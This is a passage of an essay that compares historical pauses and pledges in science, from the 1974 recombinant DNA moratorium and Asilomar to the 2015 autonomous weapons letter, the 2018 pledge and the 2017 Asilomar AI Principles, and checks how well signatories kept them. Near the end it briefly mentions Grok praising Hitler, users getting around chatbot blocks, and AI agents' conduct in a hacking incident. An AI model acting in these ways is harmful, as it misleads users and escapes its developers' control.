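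The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signatories also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the risks and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were judging potential risks with few data, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or abandoned.

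### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. The organisers invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for the US commission considering human cloning in 1997. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported the meeting's conclusion that most work should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk and revised as scientists learned more.

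The precautions came in four levels. At the lowest, staff wore laboratory coats and didn't eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks and showered on the way out. Participants also put great hope in weakened bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside a laboratory, which they thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. The main changes from the letter were these:

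| Experiment | July 1974 letter | February 1975 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Putting toxin genes into bacteria that lack them | Defer | Still defer |
| Joining animal virus DNA to plasmids | Defer | Allow at the third level, generally with weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| Giving human pathogens new resistance to useful antibiotics | Defer | Allow at the third or fourth level |
| Joining DNA from warm-blooded animals to plasmids | Weigh carefully | Allow at the third level, with weakened bacteria and plasmids |
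| Cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | No separate category | Defer |
| Growing more than 10 litres of a culture that can make harmful products | No separate category | Defer |

The conference permitted much of what the letter had put on hold, but set conditions for experiments that the letter had left to each scientist's judgement. The NIH's new advisory committee met the day the conference ended and adopted the draft as interim rules for federally funded research. The general pause had lasted seven months. The NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

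### Who complied

Cook-Deegan reports no known violation of the voluntary pause, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so violations could have gone undetected. But a scientist who broke the pause in secret would have gained little, since the main reward came from publishing first.

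The breaches that historians know about came later, under the NIH guidelines. The best documented was at UCSF in early 1977, where several groups were racing rivals to clone the insulin gene. The guidelines allowed a laboratory to use a plasmid only after the NIH director had certified it. In January the advisory committee approved a new plasmid, pBR322, pending more data. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, heard the news by telephone and began using the plasmid without realising that approval was not certification.

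Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 4 February. They made no new clones after that but went on growing and analysing the ones they had until at least 3 March. William Rutter, a laboratory head, then telephoned an NIH official, and later testified that he had tried to convey the facts without creating "a need to disclose". Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with another plasmid, which the NIH certified on 18 April. The team announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, exposed it in September.

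The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. A federal judge rejected much of that account in 1995, in a patent case between the University of California and the drug company Eli Lilly. The decision, which Cook-Deegan reprints, found that the researchers had knowingly broken the guidelines after 4 February, had kept purified DNA from the forbidden clones, and had published data from those clones as if the data came from the certified plasmid. Howard Goodman, the other laboratory head, wrote "Lay low. Not approved." in his notes of a March 1977 call to the biotechnology company Genentech.

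The judge also held that the university's misconduct made its patent unenforceable. Lourie (1997), writing for the appeals court in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed that part of the ruling but agreed that the claims at issue were invalid because the university had not adequately described the DNA they covered. Even so, neither side disputed that a breach had occurred.

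The episode did no known physical harm. Later tests suggested that pBR322 was safer than the alternatives, and the NIH certified it that July. The episode is more worrying as evidence about voluntary restraint, because able scientists at a leading university carried on for weeks after learning they were breaking a rule, once a prize was close and companies were interested. Yi cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who found that among the young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

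Cook-Deegan counts one other real violation. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad after telling them and his collaborators that he wouldn't. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. A third case, at Harvard, turned out to be a paperwork problem.

The NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978. By then biologists had found that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and most thought an accidental disaster unlikely. Cook-Deegan concluded in 1997 that the feared hazards "have not proven substantial". That doesn't make the pause a mistake, since nobody had the data in 1974, but a longer or wider one would have held back a great deal of useful research.

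### Why the letter changed what people did

The 1974 letter was a pledge as well as a statement, and several of its signers had something to lose by keeping it. Berg worked on tumour viruses and Cohen on plasmids that carry antibiotic resistance, so a rival could hardly accuse them of trying to hold back everyone else.

Their sacrifice had limits. Some of them already had frog and fruit-fly experiments under way, which fell into the class that scientists only had to weigh carefully. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods. Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, recorded the worry that colleagues would question the university's motives when its scientists were telling everyone else to "go slow". Cohen said he wouldn't profit personally. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions, and most participants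 at Asilomar seem not to have known about it.

Personal sacrifice can't be the whole explanation, because Berg had made his in 1971 and others still wanted to do the experiment. The letter also made a public request to everyone at the same time, so a laboratory that complied no longer had to assume, as Berg's had, that it was handing the discovery to a competitor.

That assurance was easier to believe in a small field. In May and June 1974, before the letter appeared, two of its signatories described it at meetings in Belgium and at Cold Spring Harbor. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side, reports that the Belgian audience generally agreed. Two European scientists at the Cold Spring Harbor meeting promptly wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization, with ten more signatories, urging it to act. Many of the people who could do the experiments had therefore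 heard about the pause from someone they knew. They also depended on one another for materials, and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the enzyme that made splicing easy.

Cook-Deegan gives the most weight to a simpler cause, the scientists' own fear. They and their staff would have been the first to catch whatever they created. When Berg had his laboratory tested for antibodies to SV40, everyone had them, although nobody had fallen ill. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with research on human fetuses, where the objections were moral and many scientists didn't share them. He writes that the federal funding ban on that research held, but the work continued in private clinics that the government could neither control nor monitor.

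Scientists soon had a second motive, because they understood that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. Cook-Deegan thinks this is partly why even privately funded researchers followed the NIH guidelines, which didn't bind them.

The NIH could punish scientists who defected by withholding money, and it later used that power. It ended several of Cline's grants early, and it held up the Harvard scientist's recombinant DNA money for five months during an investigation that cleared him. But in July 1974 there were no guidelines to enforce. The threat of losing funding probably mattered, since few biologists would want to offend the agency that paid for their work, but it explains compliance after 1975 better than compliance in the first seven months. The evidence that journals could have punished defectors is even weaker. If the judge in the insulin case was right, *Science*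 published data from the forbidden plasmid without noticing.

The request was also narrow, so biologists who put off type 1 and type 2 experiments had plenty of other work to do. They could see how the pause would end, because a meeting within months would reconsider it. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers, who hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines. He thinks scientists would have broken the later guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or less flexible.

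Finally, the signatories had proposed a committee and a conference to replace the pause, and they got both. The NIH could then turn the conference's conclusions into funding conditions almost immediately. Without that step, the conference would have produced another unenforced agreement just as commercial interest in the field was growing.

A single case can't show which of these causes was essential. Fear, a small field and a short, limited request seem enough to explain seven months of restraint, but they don't explain why most scientists still followed the rules in 1978, when fewer of them were afraid. By then, NIH funding and the threat of new laws were more important reasons to comply.

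### What the critics say

Asilomar's critics mostly accept that scientists obeyed the pause, but they object to who decided what counted as a danger. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by setting aside the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of gene splicing. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who should control research, as well as eugenics, but did not. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, adds that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent, and questions how representative the meeting was.

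Baltimore had a practical reason for the limits. The conference had three and a half days to settle laboratory safety, and if it had also taken up ethics and politics, it might have settled nothing. States were also dealing with weapons separately. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later. But the narrow agenda also suited people who wanted to get back to work. In WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, Capron, a participant, recalls that those present were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work".

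The public had almost no part in the decision. Sixteen reporters attended the meeting on condition that they publish nothing until it was over, and a few lawyers also came. Mertz, whose experiment had started the argument, thought that society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit. At an NIH hearing in 1976, Roy Curtiss, who worked in the field, warned that researchers might seem to have a vested interest in the rules they were writing. Others complained that the guidelines didn't cover private companies. The NIH published the guidelines largely as its scientific advisers had recommended.

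Critics also suspect that scientists regulated themselves to keep legislators out. There is good evidence for this in the later years. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily banned the research, and members of Congress introduced sixteen bills over a few years. Scientists, including Cohen, lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed. Cook-Deegan calls faith in scientific self-regulation arguably the main reason that demands for a law faded. He adds that the outcome might have been different if news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977, while Congress was debating the bills. The suspicion is harder to support for 1974, because the signatories themselves asked a federal agency to step in.

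A fiftieth-anniversary essay reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar protected scientists' autonomy in the short run, but that its approach has since led to "reactive distrust" of science. That effect would be hard to measure, and many other things have damaged trust in science since 1975. Still, any claim that the 1974 letter succeeded should specify what it achieved. The letter changed the signatories' conduct and led to binding conditions on federal grants, and the system that grew out of it helped scientists avoid a statute.

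### Which conditions hold for superintelligence

Comparisons between Asilomar and AI usually rest on the kind of danger involved. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites a 2015 study by Grace, which found that both groups of scientists worried about fairly novel risks from a new technology and had trouble reasoning about them. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) presents the 2023 AI pause letter as a repeat of the 1974 call. The signatories in 1974 and 2025 did both warn about something that hadn't happened yet, but a similar danger doesn't make people comply. Cook-Deegan was writing about cloning and Yi about patents, so it takes some inference to apply their explanations to superintelligence.

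The field is small in one respect, since only a handful of companies can train the most capable models. Their leaders know one another and could, in principle, agree on a pause as quickly as the biologists did. They would also be among the victims if superintelligence went as badly as the signatories fear, though they have no equivalent of Berg's antibody tests to make the danger feel real to them.

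The other conditions mostly do not hold for the 2025 statement. Berg and Cohen were asking others to stop work they were doing too, while the chief executives who would have to stop building towards superintelligence have not signed. A biologist in 1974 could turn to other experiments, but several AI companies have made superintelligence their stated goal. On Zvi Mowshowitz's narrow reading of the statement, the companies could continue most of their present work, which makes the request look more like the one in 1974. But the statement sets no date for a review and names nobody to carry one out.

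No single funder has the power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists, because the companies can raise money from private investors and customers. Cook-Deegan's account of fetal research suggests what happens when a restriction covers only public money. Commercial pressure also came late to recombinant DNA research. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, more than a year after the voluntary pause had ended, and the trouble at UCSF began in January 1977. A pause on superintelligence would have to start under the kind of competition that the biologists faced only later.

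## The 2015 autonomous weapons letter and the 2018 pledge

The 1974 letter combined a request to other scientists with a promise by its signers. AI researchers who opposed autonomous weapons used separate documents, asking governments for a ban in July 2015 and promising in July 2018 not to help build the weapons. Some signers now run companies that work with the US military, so we can check how far the promise restrained them.

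### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. These would include an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile or a drone whose remote pilot makes every targeting decision.

The signatories thought autonomous weapons were feasible within years and feared an arms race above all. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would not need rare and expensive materials, so the signatories expected every major army to mass-produce them and some to reach terrorists and dictators. They acknowledged that machines could spare soldiers' lives, but worried that this would make governments more willing to go to war. They also had a professional motive, since most AI researchers had no wish to build weapons and didn't want the few who did to turn the public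 against the whole field. Biologists in the 1970s had similarly feared that a breach of the gene-splicing rules would harm their field.

They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" was deliberate. An article in The Conversation (2015) introducing the letter explained that armed forces could still use any defensive technology they liked. By then, navies had relied for decades on guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles.

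The organisers released the letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots (2015), an international coalition of campaign groups, reported an early count of 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking all signed. By May 2026 the total had reached 34,378.

Many of the same researchers endorsed the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, one of which opposes an arms race in these weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) again calls on governments to make laws. Its signatories also promise that, because no such laws exist yet, they themselves will "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons.

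The Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge in Stockholm and called it the first "concrete action" by AI leaders after years of voicing concerns. The institute reported signatures from more than 160 companies and organisations in 36 countries, and from 2,400 individuals in 90 countries. By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures, less than a sixth of the letter's total. This may be because people are less willing to sign promises than requests, but the letter also had a three-year head start and more famous signatories.

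The best-known company to sign the pledge was Google DeepMind. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of mobile robots, and Element AI, a Montreal start-up, also signed, along with the XPRIZE Foundation and University College London. But the Future of Life Institute's list of organisations also includes the Sisters of St. Francis, a firm of architects and Liverpool Student Amnesty, none of which would have been asked to build weapons. The pledge constrains only the small minority of signatories who might otherwise work on autonomous weapons.

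Google itself is not on that list, and neither are Microsoft, SpaceX or Tesla. Musk signed as an individual, as did DeepMind's three co-founders and Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI.

The 2018 pledge is narrower than it sounds, because a company can keep it while selling the armed forces remotely piloted drones, surveillance software or programs that suggest targets for a person to approve. A broad reading of "support" could make the pledge cover much more, but the text doesn't define the word. It also doesn't appoint anyone to check compliance or explain how a signatory could withdraw.

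### Google DeepMind

DeepMind gave up very little by signing the pledge in July 2018. Earlier that year, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software analysed drone video. Google responded in June with AI principles in which it promised not to develop weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to injure people. The pledge covered only autonomous weapons, a small part of what Google, which had the same owner as DeepMind, had already ruled out.

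Google dropped the exclusion on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. Under its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but no longer rules out any kind of weapon.

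EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

Neither step clearly breaches the 2018 pledge. Google had made its broader promise on its own and withdrew it openly. DeepMind's narrower promise covers autonomous weapons, and an officer who uses an AI model to summarise intelligence reports isn't operating one. But if military engineers used the model to write targeting software for a drone that chooses whom to attack, DeepMind would be supporting the weapon's development in any ordinary sense of "support". Outsiders can't tell whether this is happening, because the networks are classified.

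The promise also matters more than it did in 2018. DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory then. Google merged it with its other main AI group in 2023, and it now builds Gemini, the family of models Google sells to businesses and governments.

Some employees objected to the Pentagon work whether or not the pledge allowed it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts an internal campaign to stop the deal. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give way to the Pentagon, and then Google quietly signed. According to Turner, Hassabis maintained that the company's AI principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 revision, unless he meant something looser, such as the company's general values.

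Turner also lobbied Jeff Dean, who had signed the pledge. Dean did not stop the deal, but he did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, a rival company that had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Signing the brief took some courage, because Dean was backing a competitor against his own employer's customer, and the cause was very close to the one in the pledge. Anthropic had not signed the pledge because it was not founded until 2021.

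Other staff left. A Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned over the company's current military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). A pledge about one type of weapon could do little for an employee who wanted the company out of military work altogether.

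### Elon Musk's companies

Musk signed the 2015 letter, a 2017 open letter to the UN on the same subject and the 2018 pledge. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (February 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI had entered a secretive competition to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands.

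The competition runs for six months in five phases, according to The Decoder. Entrants start by writing software that turns speech into instructions for air and sea drones, and they end with real-world tests. Later phases add target acquisition and, eventually, attacking the target. A defence official said that how people and machines interact would directly affect how lethal the systems are.

Tangermann, in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms*, contrasts the contest with Musk's earlier signatures and describes him as looking to develop killer drones. The contrast is fair, but whether he broke the pledge depends on what the spoken commands do. The pledge doesn't forbid a system in which an operator names each target and orders each strike, because a person still makes the decision, but it does forbid one in which the operator tells a swarm to clear an area and the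 drones choose whom to attack. The Pentagon's description, as The Decoder reports it, seems to allow either.

The pledge applies to Musk's work at SpaceX even though the company never signed it, because he promised not to participate in or support work on autonomous weapons and he runs the company. Among the prominent signatories he comes closest to a clear breach, and he would be in breach if his companies reached the later phases with a system that picks its own targets. The 2015 letter, which he also signed, contained no promise about the signatories' own work, so building the weapons would make him a hypocrite but wouldn't break a commitment he made in it.

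### Other signatories with military ties

Clearpath Robotics shows how a company can work for the military and still keep the promise. In 2014, four years before the pledge, it announced that it would not make armed robots that remove humans from the decision to fire, but would continue its military research and development. Clearpath's promise is easier to check than the pledge because it was more explicit about what the company was giving up and what it was keeping.

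Mustafa Suleyman signed the 2018 pledge as a co-founder of DeepMind and now leads Microsoft AI. Microsoft has sold software and equipment to the US military for many years and did not sign the pledge. Suleyman's own pledge still applies to him, but Microsoft's ordinary military contracts don't breach it, for the same reason that Google's don't.

Element AI stopped being an independent company in 2020, when ServiceNow, an American software firm, bought it. Treaties usually have rules about who inherits a state's obligations, but the pledge has none, and a buyer could reasonably think that it had not taken on the company's moral commitment.

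None of these cases shows the pledge stopping a company from doing something it wanted to do, but it may have done so without public notice. A manager who turned down a weapons project because of the pledge would have had no reason to announce it, and engineers may have cited the pledge in arguments that outsiders never heard about. But the known record is equally consistent with most signatories keeping their word because they had no interest in the work, and the interested ones finding that the wording still allowed them to do much of it.

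### Autonomous weapons in war by 2026

Armed forces now use a lot of AI in war, but most of it falls short of what the two texts describe. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been used a few times in conflict zones, but not widely. These activists want a treaty urgently, so they have little reason to understate how much the weapons are used.

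Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, describes broader and growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. Some of the difference probably comes from how an autonomous weapon is defined. In Ukraine a pilot often chooses the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch in case jamming cuts the radio link. Elsewhere a program recommends targets and an officer approves them. In both cases a human formally makes the choice, though an officer who approves a long list in a hurry may not exercise much control.

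The 2015 signatories were right that autonomous weapons were years away rather than decades. Their prediction that these weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" hasn't come true yet. There is little reason to credit the letter for the delay, because the governments with the most advanced programmes never agreed to the ban the signatories wanted.

### The talks in Geneva and New York

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty to which 128 countries now belong. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the Convention is a framework with five protocols, each setting rules for one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol.

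For years the talks produced little beyond general principles. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument" but did not settle whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

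Supporters of new rules have won easily every year since 2023 in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but none of the four resolutions on autonomous weapons is binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, the second in 2024 by 161 to 3, and the third in 2025 by 156 to 5. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour of the fourth, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The first resolution commissioned a report from the Secretary-General, and the second set up consultations in New York.

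Support was about as high at the start as it was three years later. The important change was in who opposed the resolutions. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but joined Russia in voting against in 2025.

Autumn 2026 looked like the best chance yet for a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a deadline of that year for starting negotiations. In August the UN and the Red Cross jointly called for urgent rules, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons, and Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards treaty talks.

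On 23 September ministers and senior officials met in New York and called for negotiations to begin at the Convention's review conference in November. Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines co-sponsored the event, and the Red Cross and the Future of Life Institute were also among the sponsors. "The time for discussions on where the action is needed is over," said Beate Meinl-Reisinger, the Austrian foreign minister, in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Christopher Musa, Nigeria's defence minister, paid more attention to the likely opponents and wanted rules that would also assure states that restraint wouldn't harm their legitimate security interests. In the same week Guterres warned against killer robots in his farewell address to world leaders, and other UN meetings discussed frontier AI.

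In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due by the end of that year. The proposal left any specific prohibitions for the negotiators to decide.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most countries present backed a version of the proposal with a 2028 deadline. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording then weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

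| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone present seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
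| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Guterres had urged the delegates that week to agree on "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty ban, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will work on a text through 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding.

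Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities". Thöni has a point, since nobody could have forced a treaty mandate through under the consensus rule. But the members had already spent three years drafting elements of an instrument of unspecified legal status, and they have now agreed to two more years of much the same work.

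Stop Killer Robots counts 98 countries that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. That is well past the tipping point in Finnemore and Sikkink's account of norms, but the critical states are missing. Supporters could still negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for landmines after the same Convention failed to produce a ban, and Løvold thinks they will have to. They could then write a strong treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country.

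### How much the letters contributed

The campaign against autonomous weapons was well under way before AI researchers published their letter in July 2015. Human Rights Watch called for a ban in November 2012. It launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other groups in April 2013, and a month later a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, recommended national moratoriums. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold their first talks on the subject. They met in May 2014 and again in April 2015. By then the Red Cross was also studying the weapons and advising governments, and Pakistan and a few other states had called for a ban.

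The organisers of the letter knew they were joining an existing campaign. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped lead the effort, said it was meant to "help move the UN talks along", according to Communications of the ACM (2015). Stop Killer Robots welcomed the signatories as "swelling the ranks" of a movement that was already growing rapidly. The letter's key phrase, "meaningful human control", had been put into circulation in 2013 by Article 36, a British group that helped found Stop Killer Robots.

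The evidence that the pledge changed what governments did is even weaker. Its text lists 30 countries as having endorsed a ban "independent from this pledge". The list includes China, which favoured a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them. The United States, Russia, Britain and Israel are not on the list.

Still, the researchers probably gave the campaign technical credibility that it lacked. In 2015 a sceptical diplomat could dismiss killer robots as science fiction, and a human rights lawyer was poorly placed to answer. Nearly 3,000 people who worked on AI and robotics could answer with more authority. Their signatures were also evidence that many of the people a weapons programme would need to hire didn't want the job. Governments upgraded the informal talks to a formal expert group at the end of 2016. The letter may have helped, but the talks were already heading that way,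 and the campaigners had lobbied for the upgrade throughout.

Most of the credit for the agenda therefore belongs to the campaign groups, the Red Cross and the states that took up the issue early. The Future of Life Institute also deserves some, mainly for its work after collecting the signatures. It now employs a head of military AI governance and sponsors meetings with foreign ministries, as it did in September 2026. This work takes years of funding and staff time, and governments probably noticed it more than either list of names.

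## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and what their signatories did

Between the weapons letter of 2015 and the pledge of 2018, the Future of Life Institute tried to get AI researchers to agree on standards for their whole field. In January 2017 it brought them together at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975, and they approved 23 principles. Several of the people involved went on to run the companies that the principles most concern, so their conduct since then is a fair test of how much a general standard affects behavior once it becomes inconvenient.

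### How the institute wrote the principles

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes the programme. It began with a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the institute, where a panel debated whether a self-improving AI would take off quickly, slowly or not at all. The main conference ran from 6 to 8 January. Elon Musk was one of its sponsors and sat on a panel about what would happen if someone built human-level AI.

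The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the principles were drafted. The organisers compiled a long list of views on how to manage AI and condensed it by looking for overlap. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting and revised the list. At Asilomar, small groups suggested changes and sometimes produced competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed everyone on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90 percent of participants.

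With a threshold that high, a small minority could block any version it disliked, which probably favoured wording that people could interpret differently. Principle 19, for example, warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed and said he agreed with it. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, who also signed, took the principle as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

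Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the meeting, described it to Gizmodo as "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity" (Stanford CIS, *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*).

### Who signed

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 5,720 signatures, and anyone can add a name. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Hawking all signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). The same announcement says that research leaders at OpenAI endorsed the principles but doesn't name them. They probably included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its research director at the time.

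Sutskever and Sam Altman attended the conference. So did Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who are listed as OpenAI employees in the Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) and helped found Anthropic four years later. Attendance is weaker evidence than a signature, because up to a tenth of the participants may have rejected any given principle. It is fair to hold Hassabis and Musk to the text, but attendance alone shows only that Altman, Amodei and Clark had a chance to object to it.

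### Racing, and talking to governments

Principle 5 is titled "Race Avoidance", but its text is narrower: teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Companies can therefore race to build stronger models and still follow the principle, provided they work together on safety.

AI companies have cooperated on safety to some extent. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. But there are also signs of corner-cutting. Google released a test version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a promise to be open about its testing, which Google denied. Musk's xAI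 released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and published one in August after researchers at rival companies had publicly criticised the company.

Hassabis could argue that he kept principle 5, since his company cooperates with others on safety and did eventually publish. Musk has a harder case to make. Releasing a leading model first and documenting its safety later looks like the behaviour the signatories wanted to prevent.

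Anthropic's position shows another weakness in the wording. In October 2026 the company published its S-1, the registration statement that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept independent evaluators but will slow the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. That doesn't breach a principle about joint action, but if every company takes the same position, they can all support cooperation and never begin it.

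Principle 3 calls for "constructive and healthy exchange between AI researchers and policy-makers". The signatories kept this principle, but it required so little that it is hard to imagine a company breaking it. Altman testified to the US Senate in May 2023 and suggested that the government license powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Google opposed the bill too, while Musk supported it. Lobbying against a bill is also an exchange with policymakers, and the principle doesn't define when an exchange stops being healthy.

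### Safe systems and lethal weapons

Under principle 6, AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and developers should be able to verify this where practical. The practicality condition applies only to verification, so the safety standard is unqualified for as long as a system is in use.

No leading developer has met that standard. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, and its developer, xAI, apologised and blamed a faulty update. Users still find ways to make every major chatbot give answers its developer has tried to block. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has investigated how AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

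Musk, Hassabis and everyone else who sells a chatbot broke principle 6 if it sets a condition for keeping a product on the market, but nobody broke it if "should" only expresses an aim. The second reading is more natural in a list of aspirations, but it means that no accident could ever count as a breach.

Principle 18 reads in full: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." The principle does not specify who should avoid one. Toby Walsh, who helped lead the 2015 weapons letter, thought in 2017 that such a race was already under way and pointed to the drone swarms the American military was testing.

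Musk's reported entry in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid an arms race, whether or not it breaks his 2018 pledge. He could reply that only governments can start or stop an arms race. The wording allows that answer, but it is weak coming from someone who had signed two letters urging governments to act. Hassabis can more plausibly say that supplying AI for classified military networks differs from building lethal autonomous weapons.

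### AI that speeds up AI research

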